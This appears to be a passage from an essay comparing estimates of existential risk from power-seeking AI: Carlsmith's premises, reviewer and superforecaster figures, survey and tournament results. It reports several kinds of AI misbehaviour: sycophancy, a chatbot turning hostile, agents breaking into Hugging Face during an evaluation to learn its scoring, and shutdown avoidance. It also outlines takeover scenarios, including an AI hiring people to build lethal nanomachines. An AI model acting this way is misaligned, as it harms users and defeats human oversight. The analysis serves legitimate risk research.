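| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI might create a good future anyway |

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the chance of all six is their product:

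0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The third and fifth premises lower the overall estimate most. A trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, so governments could still respond to a disaster on that scale.

Carlsmith treated the 5% as a lower bound, because AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. He said he might add a percentage point or two for that. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also warned that the friends and colleagues he talked to most about the subject were heavily selected for being worried about it, and he expected this to influence his judgment.

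### Why he moved above 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate was now above 10%, and he explained the change in a later essay. The original 5% assumed a 35% chance that nobody would build strategic AI by 2070, so the risk if somebody did was 5/65, or about 8%. This meant he was predicting that, once machines were better than humans at science and strategy, he would feel 92% sure that everything would be fine. He realised he expected to be much more frightened than that.

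A Bayesian's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. Carlsmith's example is someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, which did not exist when he was writing, will be frighteningly capable. She would put the risk of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her probability now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If she says 10% because the danger doesn't feel real yet, her present and future bets are inconsistent, and someone could make a Dutch book against her.

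The same rule limits how far anyone can expect their estimate to move. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 1% should think there is at most a 10% chance that they will ever raise it to 10%. Someone who puts it at 99.99% should think there is at most a 1% chance that future evidence will lower it to 99%.

The rule shows that two of a person's beliefs conflict, but not which one is wrong. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will expect a crash once she is on the plane, but that is no reason to expect one now. Carlsmith discusses this case and decides to trust his future self, who will have seen more. That may be sensible, but his estimate at least doubled because of how he expected to feel, without any new evidence that AI was dangerous.

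### The same questions put to other people

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of the report, and many reviewers gave their own probabilities for the six premises. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects these reviews and a few that arrived later. The overall estimates range from 0.00002% (David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares), a factor of nearly four million.

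Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to ask superforecasters about the premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports the results.

| Premise | Thorstad | Superforecasters (median) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic AI by 2070 | 75% | 80% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 20% | 90% | 80% | 100% |
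| 3. Alignment much harder | 0.1% | 58% | 40% | 90% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% | 65% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 0.5% | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 6. The loss is a catastrophe | 98% | 40% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 0.00002% | 0.2% | 5% | 69% |
| Overall estimate | 0.00002% | 1% | 5%, later above 10% | Above 77% |

The superforecasters gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Their figures imply a 10% chance that power-seeking AI causes a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and his imply 14%, so they nearly agree up to that point. They disagree about what happens next. If the superforecasters had used Carlsmith's probabilities for the last two premises, their overall estimate would have been 4%.

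One of those two premises, that the permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe, rests partly on a judgment about what makes a future good, and skill at predicting elections doesn't settle that. The fifth premise is a forecast, though, and the superforecasters' 5% is a serious challenge to Carlsmith's 40%.

Carlsmith didn't move his estimate far towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, nobody had tested their skill over such long periods, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would be less worried than he was. But he accepted that their lower numbers had to make him a little less worried, since higher ones would have made him more worried.

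Reviewers with the same total could have very different reasons, which a single p(doom) would have hidden. David Wallace, a philosopher, and an anonymous software engineer both put the overall risk at 2%. Wallace gave strategic AI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2070, but thought that if its misuse of power did a trillion dollars of damage, humanity would probably lose control. The engineer thought that strategic AI was 90% likely and that people would almost certainly stop it before it did that much damage. If such AI arrives, the risk is about 17% by Wallace's figures but only about 2.5% by the engineer's.

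### Whether splitting an argument shrinks its probability

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares thought the report's structure had produced its low estimate. He points out that someone who wants to sound reasonably uncertain will give each stage a probability near 50%. With n stages, the product is then about 1 in 2ⁿ, or 12.5% for three stages and 1.6% for six, whatever the subject.

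In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, by listing six stages Trump had to get through and giving each a 50% chance. Once Trump was through the first four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of getting through the other two, but he was trading at 74% on prediction markets. A candidate who survives four supposedly difficult stages is probably much stronger than the forecaster thought, and forecasters find it hard to imagine that surprise properly in advance. People also forget that an outcome can happen by a route that skips one of the stages.

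Trump is only one example, and Yudkowsky picked it because the method had failed. A commenter on the essay who had taken part in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

Some better evidence on the size of the effect comes from people who gave both probabilities for the separate stages and a direct estimate. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's answers to Carlsmith's premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, against the 1% they gave directly, although the median of a group's products needn't equal the product of its medians. In a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, which Alex Bates ran for a different purpose, the average answers multiplied to 18.7% and the average direct estimate was 23.2%.

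All three gaps are in the direction Soares predicted. Except for the superforecasters' gap, they are small, with the direct estimate higher by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. A correction of that size would raise Carlsmith's 5% to 6% or 8%, so something else must explain most of the difference between his estimate and 77%.

Soares also gave numbers for a shorter version of the argument with three premises. Carlsmith and Soares differed little on whether strategic AI is coming, at 65% and 85%. They differed much more on whether alignment would be much harder than building something that merely looked safe, which Carlsmith put at 35% and Soares at 95%, and on whether the unsafe systems would then defeat humanity, which Carlsmith put at 20% and Soares at 95%.

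Carlsmith replied that some arguments do depend on many things being true. Nobody would object, for example, to multiplying the chances that a person wins the lottery and then gets hit by lightning during a shark attack. He thought three premises were close to the minimum for AI, since somebody has to build it, alignment has to be a problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

Soares also split the case for *survival* into stages, which was a better reply than asking for fewer stages. Suppose humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Someone trying to be modest might say 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Modest estimates therefore imply a high risk when the case for survival is split up, although they implied a low one when the case for catastrophe was. Carlsmith answered that humanity might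 survive without meeting all three conditions, for example if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem, and the calculation leaves those cases out.

An argument with many alternative routes to disaster has the opposite bias. TFD, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. If someone lists ten independent ways for AI to destroy humanity and gives each a cautious 10%, the chance of at least one is 65%. Anyone estimating the risk should do it twice, once by listing what must all happen for disaster and once by listing what must all happen for survival, and distrust the result if it depends on which list they use.

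### Bates's simulation

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, by Bates, objected to multiplying single best guesses at all. It was an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a foundation financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX. The fund put the risk at 15% if people built AI that matches humans generally, and gave 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its strategy.

Bates surveyed the 42 people about each stage of a version of Carlsmith's argument. Bates then simulated the overall risk by letting each stage vary across the range of their answers, instead of multiplying the averages. The best estimate was 1.6%, and the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%.

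A smaller example shows how this happens. Suppose disaster needs three things, and each is equally likely to be a 10% or a 90% danger, but we don't know which. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| How many of the three are 90% dangers | Combinations | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |

In seven of the eight combinations, the risk is 8.1% or less, because one safe stage keeps the total low. Bates is right that the risk in a typical world can be much lower than the product of the average answers.

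But the average of the eight risks is 12.5%, the same figure we get by treating each stage as 50% and multiplying. Someone who can't tell which combination is real should use 12.5% when deciding what a precaution such as insurance is worth, even though it would be unnecessary in most of the combinations. Likewise, if the stages in Bates's survey vary independently around their averages, the average risk is still 18.7%. The 1.6% describes a typical simulated world, so it shouldn't be used in an expected-value calculation.

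The assumption of independence also matters. If the three dangers in the example had a common cause, their probabilities might all be high or all be low. The risk would then be 72.9% half the time and 0.1% the other half, an average of 36.5%, almost three times the earlier figure. Soares believes there is such a common cause. He thinks a world in which alignment fails probably also has institutions too incompetent to notice and recover. Carlsmith granted that incompetence could link the stages, but he saw no obvious connection between how hard alignment is and how soon AI arrives.

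The objection doesn't undermine Bates's practical advice. If most possible worlds are fairly safe and a few are extremely dangerous, it is worth trying to find out which kind we live in. Bates also didn't think 1.6% was negligible, and compared it to a doctor's warning that donating bone marrow to a stranger carries a 1.6% chance of death.

### The argument of the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also makes its case in steps, though it has no table of premises. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes the first step, which is that OpenAI and other large companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than humans at everything.

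The second step is that nobody designs the goals of a modern AI system directly. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and they don't know what those numbers will make it pursue later. The third step is that the system's goals will almost certainly differ from what the engineers wanted. In the book's online material, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people training an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, and would most likely end up with a mixture of many such preferences. They compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no calories.

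The fourth step, which Carlsmith also relies on, is that resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have a reason to take both from people. The fifth is that it would win. In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares described an AI that hires people over the internet to do laboratory work and uses them to make microscopic machines, which spread into everyone's bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. The last step is that people normally make technology safe by learning from failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. The authors want governments to stop the development of superintelligence until much better methods exist.

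Yudkowsky and Soares's claim assumes that somebody builds superintelligent AI, so it should be compared with Carlsmith's 8% rather than his 5%. They also claim that everyone would die, whereas Carlsmith's event includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

### From possible to almost certain

Carlsmith accepts a good deal of this. He too expects it to be very difficult to build AI that would never seek power on any input, particularly with methods that reward good behaviour and leave the system's goals unknown. But his third premise concerns the easier task of building AI that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually encounters. People can limit those circumstances by monitoring the system and restricting what it can do. He wasn't sure how hard this task would be, so he gave the premise a probability of 40%.

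Certainty of disaster therefore depends on the step from "its goals won't be exactly what we wanted" to "it will take over and nobody will be able to correct it". Suppose a thousand different sets of goals would all lead an AI to paint the barn, and training picked one at random. The chance of getting the intended set would be one in a thousand, so misaligned goals would be almost certain. But disaster would be almost certain only if nearly all of the other 999 sets also led the AI to seize power, and if it then succeeded.

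"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" answers the first part. An AI with many preferences needs only one that it could always satisfy better with more resources to have a reason to take them. That makes a motive for seizing power quite likely, but whether the AI succeeds depends on how suddenly it becomes capable, whether other systems can restrain it, and whether people notice in time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, also doubted that the remaining errors would be so bad. He thought the values of AI that escaped correction would probably be only subtly wrong, and gave just a 50% chance that losing power to it would be a catastrophe.

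The title of Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes the problem fairly. Even if three such questions each had an independent 90% chance of being settled in favor of the case for doom, the chance of all three being settled that way would be 73%.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI who defends the book, concedes in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as its authors is probably making an error, because nobody should become extremely confident about a controversial subject from one short book. He says the authors' confidence comes from many years of looking for solutions and not finding any.

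MIRI's failure to solve alignment is evidence that it can't be solved in time, but readers can't easily tell how strong that evidence is. Someone who starts with an even chance that alignment is solvable in time needs a likelihood ratio of 19 to become 95% sure that it isn't. MIRI was certain to fail if the problem is unsolvable, so to get that ratio, it must have had about a 95% chance of succeeding by now if the problem is solvable. That is a lot to expect from a small institute that did much of its work before today's AI systems existed. If MIRI instead had a 60% chance of failing at a solvable problem, its failure raises the probability that alignment can't be solved in time from 50% to only about 63%.

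### Bentham's Bulldog and the rebuttal

The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and reached a figure of 2.6%. Harms quotes his stages:

| What would prevent the catastrophe | Chance | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 30% |
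| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 40% |
| They are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had accounted for the failure of the earlier safeguards.

Harms doubts that he did so enough. The stages look connected. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than the blogger thought, so the next method should have less than a 70% chance. A shutdown after a near miss may also be less likely, because AI that beats every method may be good at hiding. Lowering the next method's chance to 40% and the chance of a shutdown to 30% raises the total to 9%. These figures are guesses, but they show that a modest connection between the stages can more than triple the result, while leaving it far from certainty.

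Harms also objects to falling back on general caution at each stage. Someone could ask whether humanity will survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years, and modestly answer 99% each time. Together, those answers imply a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone within the century. The example is fair, though it applies to pessimists as much as to optimists.

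The two men disagree most about whether current AI is aligned. Bentham's Bulldog had argued that training nudges AI towards behaviour people like, and that existing models are friendly. Harms points to Microsoft's Sydney, a chatbot that became hostile to its users, and to a version of ChatGPT that training on human approval had made sycophantic. He says Bentham's Bulldog then conceded in conversation that the models had seemed nice mainly because they couldn't act independently. That weakens the evidence for the 70%, because good behaviour by a system with little opportunity to seek power is little evidence of what it would do with more.

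The blogger's fourth safeguard depends on people being alarmed. He gives a 60% chance that a near miss would lead them to shut dangerous AI down, and Harms reads this as including a worldwide ban. His estimate of the risk is low partly because he expects people to take drastic action when alarmed. If the public learned to treat every warning as alarmism, this safeguard would weaken and his estimate would have to rise.

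This had a small test in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR concluded the following month that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a warning shot, but no worldwide ban followed. The incident was far less serious than an attempt to kill people, so it counts only slightly against the 60%.

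Bentham's Bulldog puts the risk at only 2.6% but still calls it insane. He says that a misaligned superintelligence is likelier to kill his readers than a car accident is, and encourages them to work on alignment. He adds an 8% chance of catastrophe from people deliberately misusing AI. He would put more into research and other ways of lowering the risk, whereas he thinks the book leaves readers with the idea that only a ban can help. Stopping is easy to justify if the risk is 77%, but at 2.6% the case depends on how much good the technology would do in the meantime and how far less drastic measures could reduce the risk.

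### Other readers

Other reviews focused less on probabilities. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) dismissed the book as a mixture of "third-rate sci-fi" and poor technical and political analysis. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* recalls that when he was choosing AI projects to fund, he asked MIRI what it had that better-connected groups lacked. MIRI's answer was moral clarity. By contrast, he describes most people in AI safety, himself included, as uncertain and confused. Moral clarity may be a good reason to fund a campaign, but it doesn't make the campaign's estimate more accurate.

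Timothy Gowers is a more useful test, because he had resisted the subject for years. He had put off reading the book for fear that it would oblige him to do something. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never released. He argued mainly that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now considers this one of the first objections people think of, and one with standard replies that a sceptic has to answer.

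Gowers read the book within a day in the autumn of 2026. He found it better than the reviews had led him to expect and useful for organising his thoughts, but in October he still described himself as far too uncertain to persuade anybody of a particular position. He wasn't a neutral reader, since he had already agreed to advise a safety institute. But he is an excellent mathematician who was willing to be convinced, and he came away taking the danger more seriously without sharing the authors' certainty. Harms thinks the book should have roughly this effect on someone new to the subject.

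### Premises or prior attitudes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor charge that all estimates of this kind have no basis, and a factor of nearly four million between informed people's estimates seems to support them. Part of the spread comes from multiplication, since moderate disagreements at six stages can produce a huge one at the end. But Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and a factor of 32,000 comes from just two premises, the difficulty of alignment and the loss of human power. Thorstad later called even his own figure too generous and doubted that estimating AI risk makes sense at all.

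If people were just turning their general attitude into numbers, we would expect worried people to give high answers throughout and relaxed people low ones. Soares and Kokotajlo do give high answers throughout. But Wallace, the software engineer and the superforecasters are more pessimistic than Carlsmith about some premises and much more optimistic about others, which suggests they were thinking about the questions separately.

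Carlsmith's revision is evidence on the other side. He raised his total from 5% to above 10% because the old figure felt wrong, and Bates could find no new probabilities for the premises behind the new one. Soares likewise multiplied the probabilities of his stages, got 77% and then 69%, and said the true figure was higher than either. Both used their overall judgment to correct the calculation. That isn't necessarily irrational, since people can know things they haven't managed to put into premises, but it means the calculation supports the final number less than it seems to.

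The discussions also did little to narrow the disagreement. Carlsmith and Soares exchanged detailed comments and stayed far apart, and the superforecasters' reviews moved Carlsmith only slightly. But the discussions did show where the disagreement lies. Most of it is about whether training can remove the tendency to seek power and whether people would regain control after a serious failure, and hardly any is about whether companies will want to build powerful AI. Researchers can look for evidence on the two main questions without waiting to see whether humanity survives. They can study the first by giving AI systems opportunities to misbehave, and the second by watching what companies and governments do after smaller accidents.

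## What outsiders estimate: researcher surveys and forecasting tournaments

Most of the estimates so far come from people who chose to spend years on AI risk, or whom a funder asked to review work on it. Surveys and forecasting projects include a wider range of people. Thousands of AI researchers have answered survey questions about extinction, and forecasters with good records on other subjects have spent months on the question. Their answers can show whether the rationalists' estimates are unusual, although an unusual estimate can still be right.

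### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research organisation AI Impacts, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and explains her method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. For the 2023 survey, her team wrote to everyone it could contact who had published at one of five major AI conferences or in one leading journal, about 20,000 people. About 15% took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers.

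The team randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What causes the outcome | Deadline | Median answer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 10% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way it could destroy humanity, since people might also use it deliberately to kill. The outcome in the second row therefore can't be more likely than the one in the first, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Disasters often seem more believable when a question names a cause. Researchers also tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

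The medians don't show how widely respondents disagree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question in the first row, gives the researchers' mean as 16.2%, more than three times their median, because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

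The results of the 2024 survey came out only in September 2026. Alexander reports that over half of its 1,580 respondents gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, so they had no product to promote.

The median may have risen much less since 2023 than the apparent doubling to 10% or more suggests. All three versions of the question share the phrase about extinction and disempowerment, and the version about losing control already had a median of 10% in 2023. The answers are also two years old, and Alexander expects they would be higher now. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development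 of the most advanced AI. People can want that for many reasons, so the result doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

### Who answers, and who asks

About 15% of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted in 2023 took part, and 38–51% of those gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. If none of the researchers who didn't take part would have done so, the share among everyone contacted would be only 6–8%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on whether the people who answered were typical.

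Self-selection can change the result greatly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how an audience answered a question almost identical to Grace's before a public event about AI at Harvard University. The median was between 40% and 60%.

Grace tried not to attract only people already worried about AI. Her invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention danger, and she paid respondents $50 each so that people with no special interest would also reply. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the last page, so very few left when the questions turned to extinction. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median was also 5%, so the worried respondents can't have produced that figure.

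If the 5% doesn't depend on researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, it largely reflects the answers of people who know how to train a neural network but may not have an informed opinion about the end of humanity. Researchers who had thought about it a lot gave similar or slightly higher answers, but they may have kept thinking about it because the first arguments they heard impressed them.

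Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes the survey's connection with effective altruism and argues that the framing of its questions promotes the idea of an AI apocalypse. Grace replies that in 2022 she sent invitations under various names and logos, including those of Oxford University and Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she admits this was not a careful experiment. She also says the suspicion about funders makes little sense, because her team pays respondents around $100,000 in total in order to reduce bias.

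In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a rival team, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. They avoided the framing problem by asking "What worries you most about AI?" without suggesting any answers. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that few of the answers were about existential risk. Grace points out that only 4% of the people they contacted responded, and that they apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys.

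The two surveys can both be right, because a researcher may put the chance of the worst outcomes at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Grace also concedes that literal extinction may make up little of the 5%, because respondents' comments often mentioned other disasters. But even if extinction makes up only a tenth of it, a 0.5% chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to over 40 million expected deaths. Researchers who believed this and worried in proportion would surely mention it. Either many of them don't worry in proportion to expected deaths, as the study of birds in oil ponds would suggest, or they don't firmly believe the 5% estimate.

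### How much the wording matters

Grace's surveys contain a larger inconsistency than the one about losing control. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, without help, and full automation of labour as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation should become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. But in 2023, researchers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. If asking about occupations instead of tasks can move a forecast by 69 years, a difference between 5% and 10% doesn't mean much.

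The answer scale may matter even more. Asking college graduates for odds, with examples of rare events, cut their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by a factor of 600,000. Grace doubts that a similar effect explains her results. She argues that someone who believed the chance was one in a million, but felt obliged to enter a whole number, would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many of her respondents also gave 10% or more, and it is hard to read all of those answers as attempts to express a tiny probability.

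Grace's argument about whole numbers assumes that people have a probability in mind before they see the scale. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested that many people have only an attitude, such as "possible but extremely unlikely", and choose whatever number seems to express it, which on a percentage scale could well be 5%. An employee of the institute replied that experts had mostly formed their views already, so the scale should affect them less. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that an effect of six orders of magnitude could be much smaller among experts and still be important. The obvious next step is to give AI researchers the odds version, with and without the examples.

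Reports can also differ in how they define a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines it as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The 272 AI experts in the study judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. These estimates sound far more alarming than anything in Grace's surveys, but they cover disasters as costly as Hurricane Katrina.

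### The 2022 tournament

Grace's respondents spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally saw another team's arguments before settling on their answers.

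Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. As Alexander explains in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the organisers rewarded other things, including arguments that persuaded other participants, correct guesses about what others would forecast, and accurate forecasts of events that might come before a disaster, such as a limited nuclear exchange.

At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For extinction from any cause, the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%.

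The experts were only partly outsiders. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%. One commenter on the announcement argued that spending months debating the end of the world is a normal hobby for a superforecaster but an odd choice for a scientist, so the experts who stayed were probably unusually open to strange ideas. Nobody tested their personalities, but if the commenter is right, experts in general would give an estimate below 3%.

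People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. This fits the suspicion that such numbers reflect a general attitude to danger, although the reviews of Carlsmith's report had suggested otherwise.

### Why months of argument moved so few people

Some of the reasons were practical. Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and would have preferred to focus on how suddenly AI might become superhuman. He noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning, and felt he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met. In comments on the announcement, other participants recalled arguing by written message with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. Replies often took more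 than a week, and one participant had forgotten the original reasoning by the time they arrived.

McCluskey also found that many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as another round of hype. He was unprepared to argue against this view because he had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people held it.

Superforecasters thought extinction unlikely even if advanced AI were built. After the tournament, the organisers asked them to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 0.38% to only 1%, which is also the overall figure superforecasters later gave for Carlsmith's argument.

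Alexander had put the risk of extinction by AI at 33%, and he admitted that the tournament put him in a difficult position. He usually justified disagreeing with experts by saying that they had bad incentives or didn't understand probability, and neither applied here. He lowered his estimate to 20–25%. Giving his own 33% and the experts' 3% equal weight, by taking the geometric mean as Samotsvety did, would have produced about 10%. He gave the tournament less weight because the arguments McCluskey described seemed poor to him. That is a legitimate reason, but the other side's arguments usually look poor to someone who already has a view, and the superforecasters could have said the same about his arguments.

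### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people and AI as the only subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists.

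Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4.

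Misunderstanding was not the main problem, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how much a good crux can do with a participant who puts the risk at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of some good news that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If the news doesn't come, her estimate rises to 29.7%. The average has to equal her present estimate:

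0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of danger, while many of the concerned group's best questions were about progress in alignment research, so evidence that changed one group's forecasts would often have little effect on the other's.

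The groups' views were closer than their headline forecasts. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically important fields by 2100. When the organisers extended the deadline to a thousand years and broadened the event to include AI halving the population or making human life miserable, the median forecast was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics.

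Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop lethal goals, how hard it would remain to kill every human being, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Eight weeks of discussion didn't show which of these reference classes AI belongs to.

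The definition of the event probably widened the gap. One commenter on the project said he largely shared the concerned group's views but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. The project's definition of catastrophe would exclude a world in which AI holds all the power and eight billion people live on comfortably, though Carlsmith would count that as a catastrophe.

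The sceptics still took the risk seriously despite their low estimates. One wrote that for his side "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the policy response should be the same whether the danger was 1% or 25%. Their views strongly support the charge that the rationalists' estimates are too high, but lend very little support to the charge that the concern is out of proportion.

### Checking the short-range forecasts

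The tournament also asked about the near future, and 38 of its 172 questions had answers by September 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute scored them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

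| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

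Each ratio shows how strongly a result favours the experts' view of AI progress. If the four results were independent, their combined ratio would be about 65, which would be strong evidence. But all four largely reflect one fact, that AI improved faster than expected, so together they are little more evidence than a single result with a ratio between 2 and 4.

These results concern how fast AI improves, so they don't show that the experts were right about extinction. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk was low even on the assumption that AGI would arrive by 2070. A superforecaster who fully accepted this evidence might move from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' figure. Faster progress might also leave less time for alignment research, which would raise the estimate, but the benchmarks don't measure that.

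The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. The experts had expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on the first and less accurate on the second. Across all the questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change.

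The results don't support the superforecasters' estimate of extinction either. Much of its authority came from their record of being right about other things, but the institute found a correlation close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-range risk. A real connection might still exist, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly and the participants did not differ much in accuracy. For now, though, nobody can use the accuracy scores to defend either 0.38% or 3%.

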